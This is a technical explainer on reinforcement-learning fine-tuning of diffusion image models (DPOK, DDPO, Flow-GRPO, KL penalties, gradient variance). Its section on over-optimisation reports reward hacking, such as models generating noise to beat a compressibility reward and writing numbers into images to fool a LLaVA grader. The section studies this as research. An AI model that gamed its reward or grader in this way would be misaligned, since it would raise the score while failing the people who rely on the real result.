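Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 through LoRA, with ImageReward as the reward. Their main experiment trained a separate model for each of four short prompts, which tested colour (a green rabbit), composition (a cat with a dog), counting (four wolves in a park) and location (a dog on the moon). Each run generated 20,000 images during training. They compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images from the original model, each weighted by its reward, much like a single round of RWR. Both methods penalised moving away from the pretrained model.

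DPOK reached a higher ImageReward score than supervised fine-tuning on all four prompts. The supervised models often made over-saturated images, and their aesthetic scores were sometimes lower than the original model's. Fan and colleagues also showed eight people sets of four images from each method, drawn from 160 images per model. The raters consistently preferred DPOK's images for matching the prompt and for quality. Their preference matters more than the ImageReward result because DPOK was trained on ImageReward.

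In another run, they trained on the prompt "Four roses", for which the original model tended to draw whiskey because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After fine-tuning, the model drew flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

A separate model for each prompt has little practical use, so DPOK also trained on larger sets of prompts, using 50,000 generated images per run and a learned value function to reduce variance.

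| Prompt set | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 104 prompts | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| DrawBench, 183 prompts | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The training and test prompts were the same, so these figures do not measure how well the gains carry over to new prompts.

### Which was better?

Black and colleagues also ran DDPO on DPOK's four prompts, using the same base model, LoRA and ImageReward. After 20,000 reward queries, DDPO had higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores than DPOK on every prompt. But they took DPOK's scores from its paper instead of running it again, and several things differed:

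- DDPO's learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$, thirty times DPOK's. Black and colleagues found that LoRA needed a higher rate than full fine-tuning.
- DDPO trained one model on all four prompts, while DPOK trained four models.
- DDPO had no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.
- DDPO normalised the rewards for each prompt and used 256 images per iteration. DPOK generated ten at a time and added its learned baseline only for the larger prompt sets.

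Any of these could explain the difference in scores, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the penalty helped or hurt. It does show that a short run can produce good images without a penalty.

### How DPOK limits drift from the pretrained model

DPOK's penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[\log p(x)-\log q(x)\big].$$

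The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The natural penalty would be the KL between the distribution of images from the model being trained, $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, and that of the pretrained model, $p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)$. Neither density has a closed form, so Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound on this KL.

The first step is to compare whole trajectories instead of finished images. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, the KL between trajectories splits into two parts:

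$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{0:T})\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0)\big)+\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence between finished images is at most the divergence between trajectories.

The trajectory density is a product, so its logarithm is a sum. Both models start from the same noise distribution, and those terms cancel. This leaves one divergence for each denoising step:

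$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{0:T})\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

Each step is a Gaussian, and the two models use the same variance. Substituting $x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta+\sigma_t\epsilon_t$ into the log-densities gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}}+\sigma_t\epsilon_t\|^2-\|\sigma_t\epsilon_t\|^2\big]}{2\sigma_t^2}=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2},$$

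because the cross term averages to zero. Putting the pieces together,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{pre}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

A program can compute the right-hand side by running the pretrained network on the same noisy images and comparing the two means.

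The bound can be loose. In the two-step chain of the previous section, one update moved $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.5875. The true KL between the finished "images" before and after the update is about 0.010, while the bound is about 0.024. The bound also counts differences in the intermediate steps, which can be present even when two models produce similar images.

### The gradient term that DPOK leaves out

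Write $K_t$ for the squared difference of means over $2\sigma_t^2$ at step $t$. DPOK maximises the expected value of $\alpha\, r(x_0,c)-\beta\sum_t K_t$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are preset weights, and its update follows

$$\mathbb E\left[\alpha\, r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;-\;\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta K_t\right].$$

This is not the exact gradient. Changing the weights changes the means at a given noisy image, and it also changes which noisy images the sampler reaches. The formula leaves out the effect of reaching different images on the penalty. The missing term is

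$$-\beta\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}K_t\sum_{s>t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{s-1}\mid x_s,c)\right].$$

Since $t$ counts down, the steps with $s>t$ are the earlier, noisier ones. The term is another score-function estimate that uses the penalties from later steps in place of the reward. Fan and colleagues dropped it because it was less efficient to compute and training already worked well without it.

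In the two-step chain at $\theta=0.5875$, the missing term is about 3% of the penalty's full gradient. It is small near the pretrained model because $K_t$ depends on the square of the difference between the means, while the gradient of $K_t$ is proportional to the difference itself. As the model moves further from the pretrained one, the missing term becomes a larger share of the full gradient.

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". DPOK got high ImageReward and aesthetic scores with the penalty, but without it some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Adding a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward. They attribute the difference to DPOK computing the penalty on new images from the current model, while supervised fine-tuning computes it only on a fixed set of old ones.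 This explanation is plausible, but the test used one prompt and 50 images per model.

### When the reward rises and the images get worse

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, happens when training raises the reward at the expense of what the reward was meant to measure. Black and colleagues found that this eventually happened on all of their tasks, and the images lost any meaningful content.

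With the incompressibility reward, the model ended up generating high-frequency noise, which satisfies the reward as specified because noise is hard to compress.

When LLaVA was used to reward images for showing the right number of animals, DDPO trained the diffusion model to write something like the number into the picture, which misled LLaVA. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

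It also happened with ImageReward, a more typical reward. In the comparison with DPOK, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" dropped within 25,000 reward queries. Black and colleagues did not consider this severe. They had no general remedy, and for their sample images they picked the last checkpoint before the pictures deteriorated, judging by eye.

Fan and colleagues measured how often ImageReward agreed with people about which of two images was better. It agreed on 86% of pairs for prompts about colour and 74% for prompts about counting, but only 65% for complex prompts from real users, compared with 50% for random guessing. Fine-tuning on ImageReward can therefore favour images that people consider worse.

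Reducing the variance of the gradient does not fix this. Suppose that the reward $r$ is the sum of what people really want, $r^*$, and an error $e$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r^*]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[e].$$

More samples or a better baseline give a more accurate estimate of the left-hand side, which includes the gradient of the error. With a perfect estimate, training would still move towards images that the reward scores too highly, and might reach them sooner.

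### Training on 1.5 million prompts

DDPO used at most 398 prompts, and DPOK used 183. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts from real users, with ImageReward as the reward and a gradient much like DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$. Training took about 12 hours on 128 GPUs. Human raters preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the base model's 80.3% of the time.

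They also reimplemented four other methods and trained them on the same prompts. The scores here are for held-out prompts from the same collection, and a human ranking of 1 is the best.

| Method | How it trains | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No fine-tuning | 0.170 | 5.783 | Not ranked |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Score-function gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
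| Reward-weighted | Weights the base model's images by reward | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Differentiates the reward | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Differentiates the reward | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | Trains on the current model's best images | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth. Its images were over-detailed and full of high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that methods that use the reward's gradient directly are more likely to exploit the reward's flaws. They may be right, but they trained each method until its reward stopped rising, and an earlier ReFL checkpoint might have ranked higher.

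Their own method had some protection against over-optimisation because they kept training on the ordinary diffusion loss alongside the reward, using 12 million captioned images. When they removed this loss, the pictures became grainier and less realistic, although they showed this only with example images.

Training on ImageReward also made skin tones in generated images less evenly distributed, which the reward does not measure. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the people in these images were from an even split across four skin-tone categories, with zero being perfectly even. Training on ImageReward alone increased this distance from 0.567 to 0.659. Training jointly on rewards for human preference, skin-tone diversity and object composition reduced it to 0.499. The ImageReward score was modestly lower with joint training, at 0.701 compared with 0.783 for ImageReward alone.

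### Losing variety

The expected reward does not measure diversity. If one image has the highest reward for a prompt, a model that makes that image every time is optimal. Training can therefore reduce diversity even when the reward is accurate for each image, a failure known as mode collapse.

To measure this, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, applied DDPO to a diffusion model of celebrity faces. They used CLIP features of 2,142 images per model to compute the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a collection.

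| Model | Change in its reward | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 10.34 |
| DDPO, aesthetic quality | Score up from 5.11 to 5.55 | 4.55 |
| DDPO, compressibility | File size down from 17.26 to 5.30 | 13.04 |
| DDPO, incompressibility | File size up from 17.26 to 21.59 | 8.63 |

The aesthetic reward rose by less than half a point, while the effective number of different images (the Vendi score) fell by more than half. The Inception Score, which measures quality and diversity together, fell from 2.07 to 1.58. But training on the compressibility reward increased diversity, so reward fine-tuning does not always reduce it. A higher Vendi score isn't necessarily good either, since the extra variety may come from images unlike any real face. With only one DDPO model trained per task, it isn't clear how much these numbers would vary between runs.

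To find which steps caused the change, they began sampling with the fine-tuned model, switched to the original one partway through, and compared the results. Most of the change came from the early, noisy steps, which determine the overall structure of a face.

Their remedy starts training from partly noised images, so that it mostly changes finer details. On the aesthetic task, the version with fixed starting points kept the Vendi score at 9.89 but raised the reward only to 5.18. A version that chose its starting points during training reached a higher reward of 5.41, with a Vendi score of 9.59. Neither reached DDPO's reward of 5.55, so some of the preserved diversity may come from optimising less.

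### Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

In 2023, Black and colleagues cited a study of learned rewards by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which suggested that a KL penalty might be equivalent in practice to stopping training early.

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer flow-matching model. Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models and learn a velocity from noise to image. Flow-GRPO trains the model with GRPO, which computes advantages by comparing a group of images for the same prompt. On three tasks, training with a suitable KL penalty took longer but eventually reached the same reward as training without one, and it preserved image quality. Early stopping would not have given the same result. Removing the penalty made both quality and diversity much worse.

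The penalty can lower the reward only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that training Flow-GRPO on PickScore raised that score from 22.34 to 23.31 with the penalty and to 23.41 without it. A second automatic score can miss reward hacking. The predicted aesthetic score was higher without the penalty (6.15 against 5.92), even though *Flow-GRPO* reports visible damage to the images in that case.

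The downside is easier to see when the amount of training is fixed. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained the same base model on text rendering (OCR accuracy) for 600 steps and on GenEval for 2,000. It then measured diversity and HPSv3, a predictor of human preference not used in training.

| Training | Score on the trained reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 on OCR, 0.63 on GenEval | 9.70 | 21.84 |
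| OCR, no KL | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR, with KL | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the drop in HPSv3 and nearly all the loss of diversity, but the trained rewards were lower by 0.06 and 0.13. A strong penalty can also stop a model from learning something new. In a counting experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on prompts for ten. Accuracy was 28% with no penalty, 27% with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 9% with a weight of 0.04.

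There is a simple reason why the penalty can't tell a good change from a bad one. If $\beta$ is its weight and the reward has weight 1, the distribution that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$p^*(x_0\mid c)\ \propto\ p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0,c)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the pretrained model is equally likely to make two images, but a flaw in the reward scores the worse one 0.2 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the fine-tuned model will make the worse image $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the better one. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reduces this to 1.2 times, but it also weakens the model's preference for images that deserve their high rewards.

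GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look most suspicious, because the training reward ranks them much higher than two other reward models do. It also updates the reference model periodically, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the model towards an outdated version, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. In the table, it matched the rewards of training without KL and avoided most of the damage. However, the method depends on the other two reward models not sharing the training reward's flaw.

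Other recent papers report a trade-off. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a stronger penalty preserved more diversity but reduced prompt alignment and predicted human preference, both for the paper's own method and for Flow-GRPO. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at equal reward and at equal diversity. A DPOK-style penalty made training more robust to reward hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which has no KL term.

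The direction of the KL also matters. DPOK's divergence averages over images from the fine-tuned model, so it penalises making images that the pretrained model would rarely make, but puts a much weaker penalty on no longer making images that the pretrained model made. A model that kept only 1% of the pretrained model's output, in the same proportions, would have a KL of just $\log 100$, or about 4.6. With $\beta=0.01$, a gain of 0.046 in the expected reward would offset the penalty for losing the other 99%.

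*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called DDRL that reverses the two distributions and penalises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images. This penalty becomes very large if the model stops making some kinds of real image. Zhang and colleagues' extra diffusion loss works in a similar way, because it is a reweighted bound on the likelihood of real images. The survey reports that DDRL has worked at industrial scale.

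None of these penalties corrects the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a wide range of rewards and found that training consistently produced high-scoring images that were unrealistic and full of artefacts.

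## Why is the variance so high?

The score-function estimator is correct on average, but an accurate estimate can require averaging over a very large number of trajectories. Even in the two-step chain, which has a single weight, the standard deviation of one estimate was about five times the true gradient. A text-to-image model has several more sources of noise, which are hard to tell apart because they all act at once. In a simpler chain, we can calculate each one exactly.

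### A chain with a known answer

Let the image be a single number that starts at zero, $x_T = 0$, and let each of $T$ steps add a small drift and some noise:

$$x_{t-1} = x_t + \frac{\theta}{T} + \frac{\epsilon_t}{\sqrt T}, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The reward is $r = x_0 + C$, where $C$ is a constant that every image receives. Each step adds noise with variance $1/T$, so the total noise in the finished image is the same however many steps there are:

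$$x_0 = \theta + Z, \qquad Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The expected reward is $\theta + C$ and its gradient is exactly 1. Differentiating a step's log-density with respect to $\theta$ gives $\epsilon_t/\sqrt T$, and these terms add up to $Z$ again. At $\theta = 0$, one trajectory therefore gives the estimate

$$(Z + C)\,Z = Z^2 + CZ.$$

Its mean is 1. The two terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 2 and $C^2$, so the variance is $2 + C^2$.

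When there are many parameters, a useful measure of the noise is the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{variance of one estimate, summed over all parameters}}{\text{squared length of the true gradient}}.$$

Averaging $N$ independent trajectories divides the variance by $N$, so the typical error falls to the size of the gradient with $R$ trajectories and to a tenth of that size with $100R$. For the two-step chain, $R$ was about 27.

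### A constant added to every reward

With $C = 0$ the ratio is 2, and with $C = 10$ it is 102. The constant doesn't change the ranking of the images or the true gradient. But when $C = 10$ almost every reward is positive, so almost every sample's update pushes up the probability of its own trajectory, even when the image is bad. The useful information is in the small differences between these updates, and the rest cancels only when averaged over many samples.

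The effect depends on the size of the constant relative to the spread of rewards between images, which is 1 in this chain. Real rewards often have a large constant. For example, in the Flow-GRPO run on PickScore with a KL penalty, the starting score was more than twenty times the gain from training. This is the easiest cause of high variance to deal with, because you can subtract a baseline from the reward.

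### One reward for thousands of coordinates

Now let the image have $d$ coordinates, each with its own parameter and its own noise $Z_i$. Set $C = 0$ and let the reward depend only on the first coordinate, so that $r = Z_1$. The estimate for parameter $i$ is $Z_1 Z_i$. For the first parameter this has mean 1 and variance 2. For each of the others it has mean 0 and variance 1. The total variance is

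$$2 + (d-1) = d + 1,$$

while the squared length of the true gradient is still 1. On any one trajectory, a high reward reinforces the noise in all $d$ coordinates, although only one of them had anything to do with it.

For Stable Diffusion 1.4's latent images, with their 16,384 coordinates, the ratio would be 16,385. It would be no lower if the reward depended on all the coordinates instead of one. For any linear reward without a constant, the ratio is $d + 1$, because we can always rotate the axes so that the reward depends on only the first one. The underlying difficulty is that each trajectory returns one number and the gradient has $d$ unknown components. (A pathwise gradient gets all $d$ components from a single backward pass.)

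The effects of dimension and a constant in the reward also multiply. If the reward includes a constant $C$, the total variance over $d$ coordinates becomes $d + 1 + dC^2$. With $d = 16{,}384$ and $C = 10$, that is about 1.65 million.

These figures illustrate the cause but don't predict its size in a real network, which does not have a separate parameter for each coordinate. The same weights affect many coordinates, so their gradients are correlated. For a single noisy step and a linear, centred reward with slope $a$, the ratio is

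$$R = 1 + \frac{\|a\|^2\,\|J_\mu\|_F^2}{\|J_\mu^\top a\|^2},$$

where $J_\mu$ is the Jacobian of the step's mean with respect to the weights and $\|J_\mu\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. If $J_\mu$ is the identity matrix, this is $d + 1$ again. If there is just one weight, which moves all the coordinates in the direction that the reward favours, the ratio is only 2. It can also exceed $d + 1$, when the weights have little influence over the features that the reward measures. Mohamed and colleagues likewise list the number of parameters as one source of the estimator's variance, along with the variability of the reward.

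### More denoising steps

Each extra denoising step adds a term to the estimator. The variance may therefore rise with $T$, depending on how much the steps share parameters.

If each step in the earlier single-coordinate example with $C = 0$ has its own parameter $\theta_t$, the estimate for step $t$ is $Z\epsilon_t/\sqrt T$, with mean $1/T$. The variance summed over the steps is $(T+1)/T$ and the squared length of the gradient is $1/T$, so their ratio is $T + 1$, or 51 at $T = 50$. If all the steps share one parameter, as in the original chain, the ratio is 2 for any $T$.

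A diffusion model lies between these extremes. It uses one set of weights for every step, but the step number is an input, and an almost finished picture looks nothing like the noise at the start. Suppose that the gradients of any two steps' means with respect to the weights have the same length, and that the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$. The ratio is then

$$R = 1 + \frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\rho}.$$

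| Cosine between steps, $\rho$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 50$ | $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate parameters) | 11 | 51 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 (one shared parameter) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a cosine of only 0.1, the ratio never exceeds 11 for any number of steps. Finer discretisation therefore hurts to the extent that the steps do not share parameters. A single cosine is a simplification, because neighbouring steps in a real network are probably much more alike than distant ones.

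### What happens as the steps become infinitely small?

The problem looks worse at first in continuous time. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies the value gradient, the gradient of the expected final reward with respect to the current noisy image. The score-function estimator uses this gradient implicitly. At each step, it multiplies the reward by that step's noise to get a rough estimate of the value gradient, then passes the estimate back to the weights through the network's Jacobian.

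In the toy chain, the value gradient is 1 at every step, and the estimate from one step's noise is $\sqrt T\, r\,\epsilon_t$. With $C = 0$, this estimate has mean 1 and variance $T + 1$. In terms of the step size $\Delta t = 1/T$, the variance is $1/\Delta t + 1$, which goes to infinity as the steps shrink.

The formula for a flow-matching model has the same form. With time running from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, Xu and colleagues write the one-step estimate as

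$$A\,\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{2\,\eta_t\, t\,\Delta t}}\;\epsilon_t,$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta_t$ controls how much noise the sampler adds. Because $\Delta t$ is in the denominator under the square root, halving the step size roughly doubles the variance. This rate follows from the formula. Their theorem proves something weaker, that in the limit the estimate is at least as variable as the true value gradient.

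The reason for the explosion is that one increment of noise has less and less effect on the finished image as the steps shrink, while the reward continues to vary by the same amount because of everything else. But there are also more increments. In the toy chain, the average of all $T$ one-step estimates is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt T\, r\,\epsilon_t = rZ,$$

and its variance is 2. So the $1/\Delta t$ growth is real for each step, and sharing parameters between steps averages it away.

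Earlier work on reinforcement learning reached what looks like a harsher conclusion. Munos (2006), in *Policy Gradient in Continuous Time*, considered a particle that makes $N$ moves, each of length $1/N$. It moves right with probability $\alpha$ and up otherwise, and the reward is how far right it ends. The expected reward is $\alpha$, so the gradient is 1. For large $N$, the variance of the score-function estimate is about

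$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,N.$$

At $\alpha = 1/2$, the variance is therefore roughly 50 for 50 moves and 1,000 for 1,000 moves. Every move shares the parameter $\alpha$ here too, but in the toy chain that sharing was enough to keep the variance at 2.

The difference comes from the constant part of the reward. As $N$ grows, the standard deviation of the particle's final position shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ while the average reward stays at $\alpha$, so the constant grows relative to the spread. We can reproduce this in the toy chain by giving the total noise a standard deviation of $s$ instead of 1, which makes the variance $2 + C^2/s^2$. If we subtract $\alpha$ from the particle's reward, the variance at $\alpha = 1/2$ is $2 - 2/N$, which stays below 2 as $N$ grows.

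Munos's example thus mostly shows that uncentred rewards are a problem when the exploration noise vanishes. A diffusion sampler that divides a fixed total amount of noise among more steps is less affected. Munos's solution approximates a pathwise derivative, and its variance goes to zero with the step size, but it needs the gradient of the reward.

He also says that, more generally, the variance of likelihood-ratio estimates is usually linear in the number of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the same rate for a sampled path of length $N$, whereas the variance of its "weak derivative" estimator, which takes the difference between two sampled paths, does not grow with $N$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) still lists exploding gradient variance among the effects of small time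 steps. For diffusion models, the linear rule is best read as describing the case where the steps share little or the reward's constant part has not been subtracted.

### Steps with little noise

Every step in the toy chain adds the same amount of noise, but a real sampler adds much less near the end, so the factor $1/\sigma_t$ makes the updates larger there.

Consider a chain with two steps, each with its own parameter. One step has noise with standard deviation 1 and the other has 0.1:

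$$x_0 = \theta_A + \theta_B + \epsilon_A + 0.1\,\epsilon_B, \qquad r = x_0.$$

Both parameters have a true gradient of 1. At $\theta_A = \theta_B = 0$, the estimate for $\theta_A$ is $r\epsilon_A$, with a variance of 2.01, and the estimate for $\theta_B$ is $r\epsilon_B/0.1$, with a variance of 102. The quieter step, B, therefore contributes 98% of the total variance, even though its true gradient is the same size as A's.

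Mohamed and colleagues describe a general version of this effect. The estimator's variance rises if a small change in the parameters moves the distribution so far that it hardly overlaps with the old one. A narrow Gaussian stops overlapping much with its old position after a much smaller shift than a wide one does.

In a diffusion model the factor $1/\sigma_t$ partly cancels, because the network's output also has less influence on the mean when the step is small. It does not cancel completely. For the sampler in Flow-GRPO, He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, derive a factor proportional to

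$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}$$

in front of the gradient of the network's output. With equal step sizes, this is nine times larger at $t = 0.1$, near the finished image, than at $t = 0.9$, near pure noise. If everything else were equal, the later step would have 81 times the variance. The original denoising diffusion model has a similar imbalance, since with its usual 1,000-step schedule the corresponding factor rises from about 0.14 at the first denoising step to 1 at the last.

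*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) measured the gradients during Flow-GRPO training. Gradient size varied by roughly a factor of 20 between steps and increased as the noise level fell, closely following the calculated factor. Gradient size includes both signal and noise, so it isn't quite a measure of variance.

A second experiment suggests that much of the extra size of the late-step gradients is noise. He, Fu and colleagues generated 24 images for each of 200 prompts, using a deterministic sampler with only one step made random, so that any difference in reward had to come from that step. The standard deviation of PickScore was highest when the random step was one of the first three and close to zero for steps 6 to 8, near the end. The steps with the largest gradients therefore had the least effect on the reward. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling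 Effects* (2026) also found that earlier steps largely determine the final image and that the last one or two have a negligible effect.

This imbalance comes from the sampler's formula rather than a deliberate choice about how to assign credit. *PCPO* (2025) makes this point about the DDIM sampler's weights and calls their variation a primary source of training instability.

### Every step gets the same reward

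The estimator multiplies every step's noise by the same final reward, so a step can get credit for a good image that other steps produced. This happened to the first step in one of the two-step trajectories.

In the toy chain, the estimate of the value gradient from one step has a variance of $T + 1$, or 51 when $T = 50$. If that step were the only random one, the estimate would be $\epsilon_t^2$, with a variance of 2. The noise in the other 49 steps adds the remaining 49. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) describes the same problem for generators with only a few steps. When all the steps use independent noise, the difference in reward between two images reflects the noise from every step and can't be attributed to any one of them.

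In many reinforcement learning problems, the agent receives rewards along the way, and the estimator can reduce the variance by ignoring rewards that came before an action, since the action can't have affected them. This doesn't help with a diffusion model, which receives a reward only once the sample is finished.

The starting noise $x_T$ causes a similar problem. It often strongly affects the finished image and its reward, but has no term of its own in the estimator. In the toy chain, a random starting point with variance $v$ raises the variance of the estimate from $2 + C^2$ to $2 + C^2 + v$.

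### Prompts differ in difficulty

Some prompts in a training batch get high rewards from almost any model. Suppose the constant is $C = 3$ for half of the prompts and $C = -3$ for the other half. Its average is zero, so subtracting the overall mean reward changes nothing, but the variance is $2 + 9 = 11$. The estimator reinforces whatever noise occurred on an easy prompt and discourages whatever noise occurred on a hard one.

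Pass-or-fail rewards such as GenEval are an extreme case of this. If the model always fails on a prompt, every reward is 0, so every gradient estimate is 0 too. If it always succeeds, every reward is 1 and each estimate equals $Z$. The true gradient is zero in both cases, so a prompt the model always passes adds only noise.

The gradient can also point in different directions for different prompts. If half of the prompts have a true gradient of 3 and the other half have $-1$, the average is 1, but choosing a prompt at random adds a variance of 4 even if we know each prompt's gradient exactly. This part of the variance falls only when the batch contains more prompts, not when we generate more images per prompt.

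### What the variance costs

The cost is easiest to see from the size of a safe update. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\hat g$ an average over $N$ independent trajectories, and $\lambda$ the learning rate. If the curvature of the expected reward $J$ is at most $L$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[J(\theta + \lambda \hat g)\big] - J(\theta)\ \ge\ \lambda\|g\|^2 - \frac{L\lambda^2}{2}\,\|g\|^2\left(1 + \frac RN\right).$$

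The learning rate that maximises the right-hand side is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + R/N},$$

and the guaranteed improvement is smaller by the same factor, $1/(1 + R/N)$, than with an exact gradient.

With a batch of 256 images, as in DDPO, the gradient estimate is practically as good as the exact gradient when $R = 2$. With the same batch, the best learning rate is about 70% of the noise-free one when $R = 102$, and one sixty-fifth of it when $R = 16{,}385$. *TempFlow-GRPO* followed Flow-GRPO in using 48 groups of 24 images, or 1,152 in total, which would raise the fraction for $R = 16{,}385$ to about one fifteenth.

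A larger batch allows bigger updates but costs more to generate. The number of images needed for a given amount of progress is proportional to

$$N\left(1 + \frac RN\right) = N + R.$$

While $N$ is much smaller than $R$, increasing the batch size adds few images to the total, and it saves time if there are enough GPUs to generate them in parallel. Once $N$ is well above $R$, most of the additional images are wasted. Reducing $R$ is the only way to bring the total below this limit, and it saves a lot of compute because each image requires dozens of network evaluations and a call to the reward model.

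The ratio $R$ also tends to increase during training, which slows progress. Near a maximum of the expected reward, the true gradient approaches zero, but the noise generally does not.

This agrees with how researchers describe the method. *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's slow convergence to variance. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) describes REINFORCE as computationally efficient but sample-inefficient.

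### Bias and instability are different problems

An inaccurate gradient can be the result of bias as well as variance. The expected squared error of an average of $N$ independent estimates is

$$\|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{N},$$

so more samples reduce only the second term. The pathwise gradient of a step-function reward, which is always zero, was an example of pure bias.

Methods for fine-tuning diffusion models often trade bias against variance. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradeoff for the value gradient. Methods that generate the finished image and use only its reward are unbiased but have high variance. Methods that differentiate the reward at a quick prediction of the finished image have low variance, but the prediction is poor at the noisy steps, which biases the gradient. Backpropagating through only the last few steps to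 save memory also causes bias, and Ren and colleagues found that doing so made Stable Diffusion 1.4 collapse when they trained it on an aesthetic reward.

Variance accounts for far more of the score-function estimator's error than bias does. Xu and colleagues measured the error in several estimates of the value gradient on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using four prompts, 128 trajectories per prompt and 40 denoising steps. Squared bias was less than 2% of the mean squared error in every case. The estimate that uses one step's noise had 13.8 times the variance of one that uses the finished image. The gap is large, although the experiment used only four prompts and measured gradients with respect to the image rather than the weights.

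Instability means training breaks down, with the reward collapsing or the updates growing out of control. High variance can cause this, because an unlucky update may damage the model, and the next update is then computed from worse images. But training can also be unstable with an exact gradient. If the expected reward is $-L\theta^2/2$, each update with learning rate $\lambda$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \lambda L$, so $\theta$ grows without limit when $\lambda$ is above $2/L$.

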